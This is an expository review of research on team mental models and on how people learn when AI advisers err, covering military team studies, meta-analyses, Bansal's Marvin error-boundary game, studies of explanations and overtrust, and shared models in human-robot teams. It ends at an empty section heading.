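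Mathieu and colleagues measured quality instead of accuracy because they thought several different models could be equally good, which they called *equifinality*. One good crew might have the pilot call out threats, while another leaves this to the radar operator. Either arrangement works if both crew members expect it. An average of the two crews' models would describe an arrangement that neither crew uses, so the researchers compared teams with experts whose models differed from one another. But quality by itself did not predict how well teams worked together or performed.

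### Soldiers in the jungle

Lim and Klein tested similarity and accuracy outside the laboratory with their 71 Singaporean combat teams. Three weeks after the soldiers rated the concepts, the teams carried out six tasks on a jungle circuit, such as laying an ambush and evacuating injured comrades. Army assessors rated how efficiently and well each team did each task. The table shows how the similarity and accuracy of the teams' models correlated with these ratings.

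| Mental model | Similarity and performance | Accuracy and performance |
|---|---|---|
| Taskwork | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Teamwork | 0.21 | 0.23 |

The soldiers came from three battalions with different commanders, trainers and assessors. When Lim and Klein allowed for this and considered similarity and accuracy together, similarity was the stronger predictor for taskwork (a standardised coefficient of 0.32, compared with 0.19 for accuracy). Accuracy had seemed to matter more before this analysis. By contrast, Edwards and colleagues (2006) found that accuracy predicted performance better than similarity did among pairs who learned to play a complex video game.

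Lim and Klein were surprised to find no sign that similarity helped accurate teams more than inaccurate ones. One reason may be that few teams were very similar or very accurate. For taskwork, similarity and accuracy both averaged only 0.20, and most teams scored between about 0.1 and 0.3 on each. The study could therefore provide little evidence about teams that agree closely on a wrong model, the case that worried theorists.

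Similarity and accuracy are also hard to separate because they tend to rise together. Their correlation was 0.57 for taskwork. This is unavoidable when accuracy is very high, since people who match the same expert must also match each other. For Pathfinder scores, the lowest possible similarity between two people is:

minimum similarity = first person's accuracy + second person's accuracy − 1

Two soldiers who each have an accuracy of 0.9 must have a similarity of at least 0.8. If each has an accuracy of 0.2, there is no minimum, and they could agree closely or hardly at all.

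### Combining the studies

In *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork* (2010), DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus combined 231 correlations from 65 studies, covering 3,738 teams in total. They included any measure of how knowledge was organised or distributed in a team, and adjusted the results for measurement error. The average correlation was 0.43 with team process and 0.38 with performance. A correlation of 0.38 means that differences in team knowledge account for about 14% of the differences in performance.

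The relationship was much stronger in some settings than in others. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus estimated that the true correlation with performance falls between 0.17 and 0.59 in 80% of settings.

They also compared similarity with accuracy. The average correlation with process was 0.33 for similarity and 0.32 for accuracy, and the average correlation with performance was 0.30 for similarity and 0.34 for accuracy. These differences are too small to show that either matters more in general.

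### Knowledge held alike and knowledge divided

A team can also benefit from knowledge that its members do not have in common. In a *transactive memory system*, an idea the psychologist Daniel Wegner proposed in the 1980s, members know different things and know who knows what. In a design team, for example, everyone may know which colleague to ask about the user interface and which to ask about the hardware.

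DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus found that divided knowledge of this kind was more strongly related to process and performance than knowledge held alike. In *The cognitive underpinnings of effective teamwork* (2017), Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues repeated the analysis with nearly twice as many studies. The table gives the average correlations, with the number of results in brackets. "Held alike" includes measures of both similarity and accuracy.

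| Team knowledge | Process, 2010 | Process, 2017 | Performance, 2010 | Performance, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All kinds | 0.43 (37) | 0.38 (44) | 0.38 (60) | 0.35 (107) |
| Held alike | 0.29 (15) | 0.32 (31) | 0.32 (33) | 0.39 (55) |
| Divided | 0.62 (10) | 0.44 (14) | 0.44 (26) | 0.29 (62) |

The overall figures were nearly the same in 2010 and 2017, but performance was more strongly linked to knowledge divided among team members in 2010 and to knowledge they had in common in 2017.

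The newer studies must have had very different results to cause this reversal. The correlations before adjustment for measurement error imply that the average correlation with performance fell from 0.37 in the older studies to about 0.17 in the newer ones for divided knowledge, and rose from 0.28 to about 0.37 for knowledge held in common. This assumes that the older results stayed in the database unchanged.

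Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues suggest that teams have become more specialised and more spread out, so they may depend more on a common understanding of the problem. They cite a study of combat teams in which agreeing on the goal mattered more than specialised expertise. But they did not test this explanation, and the newer studies could also differ from the older ones in their tasks or methods.

In 2010, divided knowledge may also have looked more useful than it was because of how researchers measure it. Many use a questionnaire by Kyle Lewis, which asks members about specialisation, how credible they find each other's knowledge, and how well the team coordinates. Coordination is part of team process, so a team that coordinates well will tend to score highly on both the questionnaire and measures of team process. When DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus looked only at measures of specialisation, the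 correlation with performance was 0.35, close to the 0.32 for knowledge that members hold in common.

### Teams that work apart

Niler, Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues (2021), in *Conditioning team cognition*, expected team knowledge to be more strongly linked to performance when members work apart. They reasoned that people who seldom meet have fewer chances to notice and correct misunderstandings, so their teams rely more on a common understanding. They tested this with 107 studies of 7,778 teams, combining knowledge that members share with knowledge divided among them.

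| Kind of team | Correlation with performance | Number of results |
|---|---|---|
| Members mostly work at the same time | 0.36 | 70 |
| Members mostly work at different times | 0.22 | 6 |
| In the same place | 0.35 | 62 |
| In the same place, but communicating virtually | 0.23 | 10 |
| In different places | 0.27 | 3 |

Team knowledge was less closely related to performance when members worked apart or communicated virtually, the opposite of what the researchers expected. One possible explanation is that knowing what a teammate needs is less useful if you cannot see when they need it. However, the figure for teams in different places comes from only three results, with 136 teams in total. The paper's abstract can also mislead, because it gives the figures 0.36 and 0.35 next to "temporal dispersion" and "geographic dispersion", although they are for teams that work together.

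The link with performance also seemed stronger in teams that depended heavily on outsiders (0.41, compared with 0.32 in more independent teams). The same was true of teams that were mixed in characteristics such as gender or age (0.42, compared with 0.32), and of teams without a clear leader (0.35, compared with 0.28 with one). But these differences became uncertain or disappeared when Niler and colleagues allowed for the kind of knowledge and how researchers had measured it. The differences for working at different times and in different places remained, but the analysis could not fully separate their effects because the two usually occur together. How long a team had been together, whether hours or years, made little difference.

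### Does the mental model cause the performance?

Teams with better mental models might perform better for some other reason, such as ability, which could also explain the B-29 crews' results. In *Team Composition, Cognition, and Effectiveness* (2010), a study of 67 three-person teams in a simulated search-and-capture task, teams with higher average cognitive ability had more accurate and more similar models. Training and leadership could also improve both models and performance. In Lim and Klein's study, the battalion a team belonged to accounted for 29% of the differences in performance ratings. Success could also produce agreement, since a team that keeps doing well has little reason to question how it works.

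Raters may also inflate the link between similar knowledge and team performance, since they may give a team too much credit for its results when they see it working smoothly. In the 2010 analysis, similarity of knowledge had an average correlation of 0.42 with subjective ratings of performance, but only 0.26 with objective measures such as the number of targets destroyed. However, objective measures can depend on events outside the team's control, which would make the link look weaker than it is.

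Lim and Klein dealt with some of these problems by measuring the soldiers' mental models before measuring their performance and by controlling for differences between battalions. They could not rule out that more capable teams both had better mental models and performed better.

DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus acknowledge that they did not address causation. The similarity of team members' knowledge had nearly the same average correlation with performance in experiments (0.31) as in other studies (0.32), but this does not establish whether similarity improves performance. An experimenter can assign a team to a type of training but cannot directly assign it a mental model, so even in an experiment, the teams that end up with better models may be the more capable ones.

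The tank-platoon experiment shows the difficulty. Marks and colleagues found that leader briefings and training in team interaction affected the students' mental models, and that teams with better models communicated and performed better. The training could have worked in two ways:

```
briefings and --> mental --> communication --> performance
training          models                           ^
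    |                                              |
    +------> motivation, practice, other skills ---+
```

The experiment is good evidence that training can change a team's models, but weaker evidence that the changed models improved performance, because a briefing might also motivate people or teach them something else useful. *Process mapping and shared cognition*, which cites this experiment as one of the first of its kind, notes that the field had plenty of theory but far fewer methods for developing shared models.

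There is better causal evidence that groups benefit from knowing who knows what. Richard Moreland and colleagues had found that groups performed better when their members trained together rather than separately, but training together might have helped only by improving their communication. So Moreland and Larissa Myaskovsky (2000) trained the members of some groups separately but told them about one another's skills. These groups did as well as those that had trained together, which suggests that knowing about each other's skills was enough to produce the benefit.

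If similar models improve performance, they may do so by making people more confident in their team rather than by helping them predict each other. Mathieu and colleagues later studied 422 air traffic controllers in 43 US Navy teams, and found that teams with more similar models of the task were more effective. Members' confidence in their team mediated this link, but working in an effective team could also make people more confident.

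### Cognition as interaction

Nancy Cooke, who had helped to develop ways of measuring team knowledge, came to think that a team's cognition consists of what its members do together as they work, especially how they communicate. Cooke, Jamie Gorman and others published this theory, called *interactive team cognition*, in 2013. The theory implies that researchers should study a team's exchanges as they happen instead of testing each member and averaging the scores.

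Much of Cooke's research used a simulated drone with a crew of three: a pilot, a navigator and a photographer. The navigator tells the pilot about the next target, the pilot adjusts the drone's height and speed to suit the camera, and the photographer reports when the picture is good enough to move on. All three might know this sequence perfectly and still fail because the navigator passes on the information too late. Researchers could find that delay in a record of the crew's messages, but not by testing what each member knows.

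Gorman, Cooke and Polemnia Amazeen (2010) used this simulation to compare three types of training. Some teams had *cross-training*, in which people learn about their teammates' jobs to build shared knowledge. For others, the experimenters disrupted the usual communication during practice, so the crew had to find new ways to coordinate. The remaining teams learned standard procedures. Cross-training increased shared knowledge of teamwork, but the teams that had practised with disruptions did best on two of the three missions that tested how well teams adapted to new conditions, and the cross-trained teams did best on the other. The experiment had only 26 teams, but it shows that training that builds shared knowledge is not always the best preparation for a new situation.

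Supporters of team mental models can accept that interaction matters. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus quote the organisational psychologists Steve Kozlowski and Daniel Ilgen: "Process begets structure, which in turn guides process." On this view, crew members learn from their exchanges, and what they learn affects how they communicate next time.

Team knowledge also appears to be more than a by-product of how well people work together. In the 2010 analysis, team process and cohesion (how attached members feel to their team) together explained 11.6% of the differences in performance, and adding team knowledge raised this to 18.4%. In the 2017 update, adding knowledge raised the figure from 11.7% to 16.7%. If knowledge were only a by-product, it should have added little.

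But this argument depends on how well the studies measured interaction. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus found little consistency in what researchers counted as team process. They also note that the vast majority of studies measured explicit process, not the implicit coordination that the idea of a team mental model was meant to explain. A general rating of coordination can also miss when a single message was sent, and timing matters most in Cooke's theory.

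Knowledge and interaction may also depend on each other. *Shared mental models as moderators of team process-performance relationships* describes an experiment in which teams used construction-planning software. Working together well improved performance more in teams whose members had more similar models of teamwork. For example, a navigator's brief warning is more useful if the pilot already understands why it matters.

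## Knowing when an AI adviser will err, 2012 to 2026

AI systems often give a wrong answer as fluently as a right one, so the person taking the advice has to judge which answers to accept and which to check. Suppose a program predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days, and is right nine times out of ten. A doctor who can recognise when its prediction is wrong will benefit much more from it than one who can't.

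Knowing when a program fails is part of a functional model of it. Early studies of people's models of AI systems also tested whether users benefit from a structural model, as Kieras and Bovair had done with the control panel.

### A music recommender and a word game

In *Tell me more?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012) taught people how a music recommender worked and studied how they adjusted it to their taste. Participants quickly built accurate mental models of the recommender, and those whose models improved most were more likely to adjust it to their satisfaction. Kieras's conditions would predict this, because a listener who knows how the program uses feedback can work out what feedback to give it. However, people who cared more about the music might have both learned more and put more effort into the adjustments.

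In 2013 the same group compared explanations that differed in *soundness* (how accurate they were) and *completeness* (how much they covered). Completeness seemed to matter more. Adding certain kinds of information improved people's mental models and made the explanations seem more worth the effort of reading.

Katy Gero and colleagues (2020) studied what a user's model of an AI system contains by having people play a game in which they guessed an AI partner's secret word from its one-word clues. They concluded that a player's model has three parts: how the partner behaves in general, what it knows about various topics, and how it produces a single output. For example, a player might believe that the partner takes earlier guesses into account, knows more about animals than about films, and chose the clue "keys" because the word is "piano". Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing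 Humans’ Mental Models of AI*, cite this study among the evidence that people who perceive an AI partner more accurately tend to do better with it.

A listener knows at once whether a song was a bad choice, and a player soon learns whether a guess was right. A doctor has to decide whether to accept advice before finding out if it is correct, which is harder.

### Marvin and the assembly line

*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) focused on this decision. It defined a system's *error boundary* as the division between the cases the system gets right and those it gets wrong. If the hospital program always fails for young patients with low blood pressure and is right about everyone else, its error boundary is simple and consistent. A doctor who knows this boundary can ignore the program's advice about those patients.

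Bansal and colleagues expected three things to make an error boundary harder to learn:

- It is complicated. The program might fail for young patients with low blood pressure and also for old patients with high blood pressure.
- It is inconsistent. The program might be wrong about 90% of the young patients with low blood pressure and right about the rest.
- Each case has many features, so the doctor has more possible patterns to consider.

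An error boundary can also seem inconsistent because the program uses information the person lacks. Two patients who look the same to a doctor may differ in a recent test result that changes the program's answer.

To test these ideas, Bansal and colleagues built a game in which objects passed along an assembly line and players decided whether each was defective. An AI system called Marvin recommended an answer. Players could accept it or press a "compute" button to get the right answer. They then saw the result and how much they had earned. The experimenters generated the rule for defects at random, so players could not learn to spot defective objects themselves and could do well only by learning when Marvin was wrong. The experimenters hired 25 workers for each condition through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks.

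Accepting Marvin's advice earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong. Pressing the button earned nothing. If *p* is the chance that Marvin is right, then:

average earnings from accepting = 4p − 16(1 − p) = 20p − 16

This is above zero only if *p* is more than 0.8, so a player should accept the advice only when more than 80% confident in it.

The table shows what players with different mental models of Marvin would earn if Marvin were wrong about 10% of objects, all of them small circles. The 10% error rate is invented.

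| What the player believes | What the player does | Average earnings per round |
|---|---|---|
| Marvin is always right | Accepts everything | 2.0 cents |
| Marvin is wrong about small circles | Rejects exactly the wrong advice | 3.6 cents |
| Marvin is wrong about all small objects | Also rejects good advice in another 20% of rounds | 2.8 cents |
| Marvin is wrong only about small red circles | Misses half the errors | 2.8 cents |

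The last two players earn the same amount. One has too broad a model and rejects 20 good recommendations in every 100 rounds, losing 4 cents each time. The other has too narrow a model and accepts five bad recommendations in every 100 rounds, losing 16 cents each time.

Workers' decisions generally improved with practice. Bansal and colleagues follow one worker whose version of Marvin was wrong about small circles. After losing money on a small red circle, the worker began rejecting Marvin's advice on small red circles but still accepted it on small blue ones. After more losses, the worker rejected the advice on those too, then made another mistake on a red one before apparently realising that colour was irrelevant. Most of the wrong decisions came in the first 45 rounds.

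Workers earned more when one description, such as "red and square", covered all of Marvin's errors than when they had to learn two, such as "red and square, or small and circular". They generally earned less when the objects had more visible features. But they earned more when a single description had more conditions, which Bansal and colleagues attribute to the errors becoming more specific.

Workers also did better when Marvin's errors were more consistent. When all the errors were on objects that fitted the description, workers learned to make the best choice, even if Marvin was sometimes right about such objects. But they found it harder to trust Marvin when it was wrong about 70% of those objects than when it was wrong about all of them. When Marvin was wrong about 85% of the objects that fitted the description and 15% of the others, only about half the workers made the best choice,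 and they hardly improved.

The payoffs may partly explain this. Accepting Marvin's advice earns an average of 4 cents when Marvin is always right, but only 1 cent when it is right 85% of the time. Workers therefore gained little from trusting Marvin in the right places, and an occasional error there could easily have made them doubt a correct model.

The experiment is better evidence about which boundaries are easier to learn than about how well people learn them. Bansal and colleagues dropped the lowest-earning quarter of workers to remove careless ones, but some of those dropped may have tried hard and failed. Workers also found out immediately whether Marvin had been right, while the doctor in the hospital example might wait 30 days and would have to remember the case well enough to learn from it.

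Still, the payoffs show why a more accurate adviser is not always more useful. A system that is right 90% of the time but errs unpredictably earns the player 2.0 cents a round, while one that is right 85% of the time earns 3.4 cents if the player can always recognise its errors. Even a system that is right only half the time would earn 2.0 cents on that condition. The game exaggerates the value of a poor adviser, because pressing the button costs nothing and always gives the right answer, whereas a doctor who ignores the program has to spend time on the case and may get it wrong.

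Researchers have been slow to follow this up. In July 2026 the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society published *Navigating AI Errors*, which notes that little earlier research had compared the effects of different patterns of AI errors.

### How an improvement can make things worse

People learn a system's error boundary from experience, so their knowledge can become outdated when developers update the system. In a companion study, also from 2019, Bansal and colleagues found that updating a system to a more accurate version could lower the joint performance of the person and the system if the new version made errors in cases where users had learned to trust the old one.

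This invented example uses Marvin's payoffs. The old version is wrong about small circles, which make up 20% of the objects, and the player knows this. Each update halves the number of errors.

| Version | Where it is wrong | Accuracy | Earnings with the player's old model | Earnings once the player learns the new boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Small circles (20% of objects) | 80% | 3.2 cents | n/a |
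| Update A | Small red circles (10%) | 90% | 3.2 cents | 3.6 cents |
| Update B | Large squares (10%) | 90% | 1.2 cents | 3.6 cents |

After update A, the player keeps rejecting advice about all small circles. This is now too cautious, but the player earns no less than before. After update B, the player rejects good advice about small circles and accepts bad advice about large squares, so earnings fall by more than half even though the system has improved. Earnings recover only when the player learns the new boundary, and until then each accepted error costs 16 cents.

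Bansal and colleagues measure this property as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. They call it *backward compatibility*, software engineers' term for new versions that still work with older programs. It is 100% for update A but 87.5% for update B, because the old version was right about 80% of all objects and the new one is wrong about an eighth of those. Bansal and colleagues suggest that developers penalise these new errors when they train an update. This could reduce accuracy somewhat, which would be worthwhile only if users had learned the old boundary.

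### One general ability

The players on the assembly line had no reason to expect anything in particular of Marvin. But outside the laboratory, people have beliefs about AI before they use a system, and those beliefs affect what they learn from it.

Kelly and colleagues measured such beliefs in January 2023 with 203 Mechanical Turk workers. Each worker answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of a partner, either another person or an AI system. The experimenters had chosen language models that were about as accurate as the human partners on each topic.

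Workers who never learned the actual scores expected a human partner to get 0.8 more questions right per set than they would themselves, and an AI partner to get 3.0 more. Workers who saw both scores after every set adjusted their estimates over the first four to six sets and then changed them only slowly. After all 16 sets, they still rated the more accurate AI partners about 0.6 points higher than equally accurate people. They also expected the less accurate partners of both kinds to do about as well as themselves, although these partners scored about three points lower.

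Kelly and colleagues then used *item response theory*, a statistical method for working out students' abilities from their test results, to infer what the workers believed. In simplified form:

estimated score = f(perceived ability − perceived difficulty)

Here *f* converts the difference into a score from 0 to 12, allowing for some randomness. To test whether workers thought a partner had one general ability or a separate ability in each topic, the researchers fitted both versions to part of the data and tested them on the rest. Guessing at random among the 13 possible scores gives a worker's actual estimate a probability of 7.7%. For AI partners, the version with one ability gave it a typical probability of about 16%, and the version with four abilities about 18%. The difference is small, but other statistical tests also favoured four abilities, so workers noticed that their partners had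 strengths and weaknesses.

However, workers expected an AI partner's abilities to rise and fall together much more than a person's. When an AI partner did badly in one topic, workers lowered their estimates of its ability in all four, including topics in which they had been underestimating it. Someone who thinks this way will be slow to find an error boundary that runs between topics. Workers also based their estimates of human partners on their own ability, but did so less with AI partners.

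These results partly reflect when the experiments were run. Workers expected the AI partners to outscore people, and they were wrong only because the experimenters had picked language models that did not. The same expectation would be more accurate for current models. The belief in one general ability may last longer, and newer experiments suggest that people do carry expectations from one task to another.

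In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used a simulated AI system for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. The system's accuracy differed between tasks. People whose estimate of its accuracy was 10 percentage points higher at the end of one task started the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. Biswas and colleagues would expect a rational user to start afresh with each task. This seems too strict, since doing well at one task can be some evidence of ability at another, though the people in the experiment could not have known how much.

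Within each task, participants changed their estimates in the right direction but only about half as much as they should have by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. If the evidence justified lowering an estimate from 80% to 70%, for example, they would lower it to about 75%. They decided whether to accept an answer based mainly on these estimates, and less on confidence in their own ability, which had influenced the operators in Lee and Moray's simulated plant.

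People may also extend their expectations of one AI system to others. *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* reports four experiments in which people generalised more widely from an AI system's error than from a comparable human error, apparently because they thought AI was inflexible and unable to learn from its mistakes.

### Failing at easy tasks

AI systems sometimes fail at tasks that people find easy and succeed at ones that people find hard. This could confuse anyone who expects an AI system to make mistakes on the same tasks as a person. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, predicted that failures at easy tasks would put people off more than failures at hard ones.

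They showed 577 American adults an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams. Participants saw one, three or five failures, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a prize of 50 cents if it succeeded. The design of the auction meant that their best strategy was to bid what they thought this chance was worth. If they expected the tool to succeed as often as it had in the demonstration, its value to them is easy to work out:

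| Failures seen in ten attempts | Value if the success rate stays the same | Average bid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 cents | 27 cents |
| 3 | 35 cents | 24 cents |
| 5 | 25 cents | 21 cents |

The value falls by 20 cents between the first row and the last, but the bids fell by only 6 cents. Lee and See call this poor resolution. But participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so low bids may also reflect doubts about their own skill or a reluctance to gamble.

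People who had seen failures on simple diagrams bid an average of 23 cents, compared with 25 cents for those who had seen failures on complex ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Anthis and colleagues suggest that both patterns were equally easy to notice because all the errors were at one end of the range of difficulty. If so, people may not mind an unusual error boundary as long as they can see where it is, which would fit the results from the assembly line. The researchers propose testing this by varying how easy the pattern is to learn.

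### Telling people where a system fails

Developers who test a system often know some of its weaknesses and could tell users about them. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tried this with what they call *behaviour descriptions*, short statements of how well a system does on a particular kind of case. One of their examples is that a spam filter wrongly flags marketing emails 53% of the time. Developers could instead retrain the system to remove a weakness, but this can create others, and the necessary data may be expensive.

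Cabrera and colleagues ran three experiments in which a total of 225 people identified fake reviews or classified satellite images or birds. One group worked alone. A second had help from an AI system and learned that it was 90% accurate. A third had the same help and also saw a description of the system's behaviour whenever a case belonged to one of two kinds on which the system did much worse. Those two kinds made up 10 of the 30 cases.

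The descriptions could improve accuracy in two ways. People corrected more of the system's errors in cases that had a description, and they relied on the system more in the others. The second effect makes sense because a warning about some cases implies that the rest are safer. The descriptions had no significant effect on how much people said they trusted the system or how helpful they found it. One would expect this if people had learned which cases to trust the system on, rather than to trust it more or less overall.

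The benefit of describing the system's weaknesses varied. A description adds little if the system's mistakes are already obvious, and its value also depends on whether people can do better themselves. If there are only two possible answers, a person who knows the system is wrong also knows the right answer, but a person who rejects the system's identification of a bird may still have to choose among several species. Cabrera and colleagues also drew a third of the cases from the system's weak areas. If such cases are rare in ordinary use, the descriptions will improve overall accuracy by less. Developers can describe only the weaknesses they have already found, and they would have to revise the descriptions after an update.

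### Does an explanation improve the model or only acceptance?

A behaviour description covers what a system tends to get wrong, while an explanation shows why it gave a particular answer, for example by highlighting the words that led it to call a review fake. Researchers in *explainable AI* have developed many ways to produce these explanations, partly in the hope that users will notice when the reasons are bad.

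Cabrera and colleagues cite several studies in which explanations may have made people rely more on a system whether it was right or wrong, so that the two together did worse than either alone. The students who looked for camouflaged soldiers had responded similarly when they learned why their automated aid might err.

Explanations that improve people's mental models should make them better at predicting what the system will do. *Evaluating XAI* compared two kinds of explanation, rules and examples of past cases. According to a summary of the paper, rules helped people identify the factor that had decided a piece of advice, examples did not clearly help with this, and neither taught people to predict the system's behaviour. So someone can understand each answer after seeing it and still not know what to expect next.

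A general explanation of how a system works can have a similar result. Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026), in *From Use to Oversight*, asked 48 people with little experience of AI writing tools to write a cover letter with one. Half watched a video about how to use it. The others watched a longer video that also explained how the tool generated its suggestions. The experimenters had planted spelling and grammar mistakes in some of the suggestions.

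People who saw the longer video understood the tool better, as the experimenters intended. But they accepted more suggestions with mistakes, relative to the length of their letters, and their finished letters contained more errors. The experimenters had expected them to catch more of the planted mistakes. The two groups' letters were about equally good in relevance, flow and tone. Rismani and colleagues suggest that understanding the tool may have made people overtrust it.

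The result is uncertain because the main experiment was small and its analysis of accepted mistakes was exploratory. A pilot with eight people also found the opposite pattern, with grammatical errors in 11% of the suggestions accepted by those who saw the longer video, compared with 22% for the others. Still, it would not be surprising if the longer video failed to help, since a writer can know that a program continues the last sentence with likely words without knowing which suggestions contain a spelling mistake.

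An estimate of how likely an answer is to be right is more directly useful. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes experiments by Ruth Cohen, Sarit Kraus and colleagues that compared four kinds of support for people using an AI system. In one experiment, people caught 16.2% of the system's mistakes when it gave a fluent explanation and 37.5% when it gave only its estimated chance of being right. The researchers first presented this as a "persuasion paradox". Their August 2026 revision reported that the differences between the four kinds narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .055) and that no single kind was best for every task. SmarterArticles concludes that explanations reliably raise confidence but not accuracy, and that their value depends on whether the reader can check them. For example, a reader can follow the steps of a calculation but may be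 unable to check a plausible account of an unfamiliar historical event.

People may accept wrong answers even without a persuasive explanation. *AI is Making People Worse at Spotting Mistakes* (Illingworth, 2026) reports an October 2026 study by researchers at Stanford University and the UK government's AI Security Institute. The 416 participants judged whether an AI system's outputs were accurate, unbiased and safe. They were right 62.5% of the time on their own, and 61.7% or 64.5% of the time with help, depending on which of two AI assistants they used. With help, they did better where the AI was right, but where it was wrong they caught only 20.6% of the mistakes, compared with 36.7% on their own. An employer who looked only at overall accuracy would miss this difference.

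AI advice also affects whether people answer at all. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”*, ran five experiments in which 3,132 people could decline to answer difficult questions. The researchers chose questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. According to Constantin (2026), in *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, access to the advice reduced "I don't know" responses from 44% to 3% and accuracy from 27% to 9%, and nearly doubled people's confidence.

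These figures show how readily people accept an answer to a question they would otherwise have left unanswered. They do not show that AI advice makes people less accurate overall, because the advice was wrong by design. When Marcoccia and colleagues rewarded correct answers and penalised wrong ones, people asked for the advice less, followed it less and answered more accurately. They also said "I don't know" more often, though still far less often than people who had no access to AI. Players in the Marvin study faced penalties too, but they had many rounds to learn what Marvin's mistakes had in common.

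## Shared models between people and machine teammates, 2017 to 2026

In the studies of AI advice, a person such as a doctor could learn where a program tends to fail, but the program kept no record of what the person knew. Members of a good human team each know something about what the others need, and researchers have tried to build machines that also track what their teammates need.

For example, a thermostat that learns its owner's habits has a model of her, such as a record that she gets home at six and likes the house at 68°F. She has a model of the thermostat, which may be the valve theory. Both also have a model of the task, which covers how warm the house is and how quickly it heats up. Any of these models can be wrong while the others are right. If the owner starts getting home at four, the thermostat's model of her is out of date, even if the thermostat still predicts the temperature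 of the house perfectly.

A machine such as a tide predictor can have a model in Craik's sense without having a mind. In *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams*, Andrews, Lilly and colleagues (2022) apply the idea to any expectations about a task or teammate that let a system act usefully in advance. They note that most AI systems have something like a model of their task but make no inferences about the people who use them.

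### A robot's record of what people believe

In 2017 the computer scientists Matthias Scheutz, Scott DeLoach and Julie Adams proposed a detailed design for robots that would make such inferences. Each robot would have access to logical statements about what every team member can do, believes and is trying to achieve, and about the team's roles, duties and equipment. Rules would keep these statements up to date. For example, if a robot saw a teammate at the north door, it would record that the teammate was there.

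One of their examples shows why a robot might need to record beliefs as well as facts. A medic needs a medical kit, and nobody can contact her. Two robots have kits. The first is closer, but the robots' records show only that she believes the second has one. If the first robot went to meet her, she would probably be walking towards the second. So the second robot goes to meet her, and the first takes its kit to another place that needs one.

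The design also includes estimates of people's workload, based on signs such as heart rate and speaking speed, so that a robot could take over a task from someone who was overloaded. Robots can keep their information consistent more easily than people can, because they can all use a single store of knowledge. Scheutz and his colleagues had built only parts of the design by then.

In 2020 Gervits, Thurston and colleagues tested the shared store in *Toward Genuine Robot Teammates*. Participants played an astronaut on a virtual spacecraft orbiting Mars. They marked rocks and radiation zones on a map as a rover reported them, while two robots repaired damaged fuel tubes around the ship. A robot could repair a tube only after the participant had switched it off. The robots shared their knowledge for half the participants. For the rest, each robot had its own store, which included the other robot's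 actions only if the participant reported them.

| | Separate knowledge | Shared knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in marking the map | 63% | 81% |
| Damaged tubes repaired | 35% | 54% |
| Average time before the task ended | 516 seconds | 689 seconds |

Robots with separate knowledge were more likely to end up in the same part of the ship, leaving tubes elsewhere unrepaired. Participants in the two groups reported similar workloads. The analysis covered only 26 people, after Gervits and colleagues excluded eight whose very poor results suggested they had not followed the instructions and two who had technical problems.

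They called this the first empirical support for the idea that shared mental models help teams of people and artificial agents. But the robots had no representation of what the participant knew or wanted. The experiment therefore shows that robots work better with a person when the robots share information with each other. It did not test whether a robot benefits from a model of the person.

### Measuring both sides

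Andrews and colleagues objected that this line of work treated a shared model as something a single robot could have. To find out whether a model is shared, a researcher has to compare the robot's records with what the person believes. Neither the 2017 design nor the 2020 experiment made this comparison, and the review found no study that had measured both the robot's model and the person's.

Researchers designed most of their methods for people, so applying them to machines is difficult. A robot that stores logical statements can print them out, but a neural network has no such list. The review suggests asking the person and the machine the same factual questions about the task and the team, such as which tube a robot will repair next. Language models can now answer such questions in ordinary words, although their answers may not match what they then do.

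In their review, Andrews and colleagues also ask whether similarity is the right thing to measure. Catholijn Jonker and colleagues had argued in 2010 that it was, and that accuracy should not count. This can make sense among people when several arrangements would work equally well. But much of a machine's behaviour is fixed. If a robot always waits five seconds between actions, a person who expects it to start at once is wrong, and the robot will not adjust. In such cases Andrews and colleagues would measure how accurately the person's model matches the machine's behaviour.

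### What people and programs can infer about each other

Walsh (2023), in *Shared Mental Models in Human-Agent Team Decision Making*, studied both directions with a task about a city hit by a storm. In one experiment, people decided where to place a resource using six map layers, such as flooding, power cuts and population. A program then used their clicks and viewing times to classify them as relying on a few layers or on many. It agreed with Walsh's classification 92% of the time for a map of Chicago and 81% for Houston.

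Walsh had also inferred people's strategies statistically, from their behaviour and results, so these figures measure agreement between two inferences and do not establish what anyone was thinking. Between the first city and the second, 87.5% of participants changed which layers they relied on, mostly by one or two layers, so a program would have to keep updating its model of them.

In another experiment, 32 people judged an AI system that chose where to put a generator. They were told the conditions it was supposed to meet and rated how well it had met them on a seven-point scale. Their ratings were 96% accurate when it had met none of the conditions, 90% accurate when it had met all of them, and about 80% accurate in between. They rated the system too highly when it had met most of the conditions and too harshly when it had met few. They could still nearly always identify which condition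 it had broken, apart from the least important one. People may therefore know what an AI system got wrong and still rate it too close to "good" or "bad" overall. Learning a system's error boundary would be harder, because users seldom have a list of conditions to check.

Walsh's final experiment varied whether the user had a model of the AI system, the system had a model of the user, or both. Teams performed better when the user and the system each had a model of the other, but the effects were mixed when only one did. Users looked up less information when the system had a model of them, but having a model of the system did not significantly change how much they looked up.

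### One person and two AI agents

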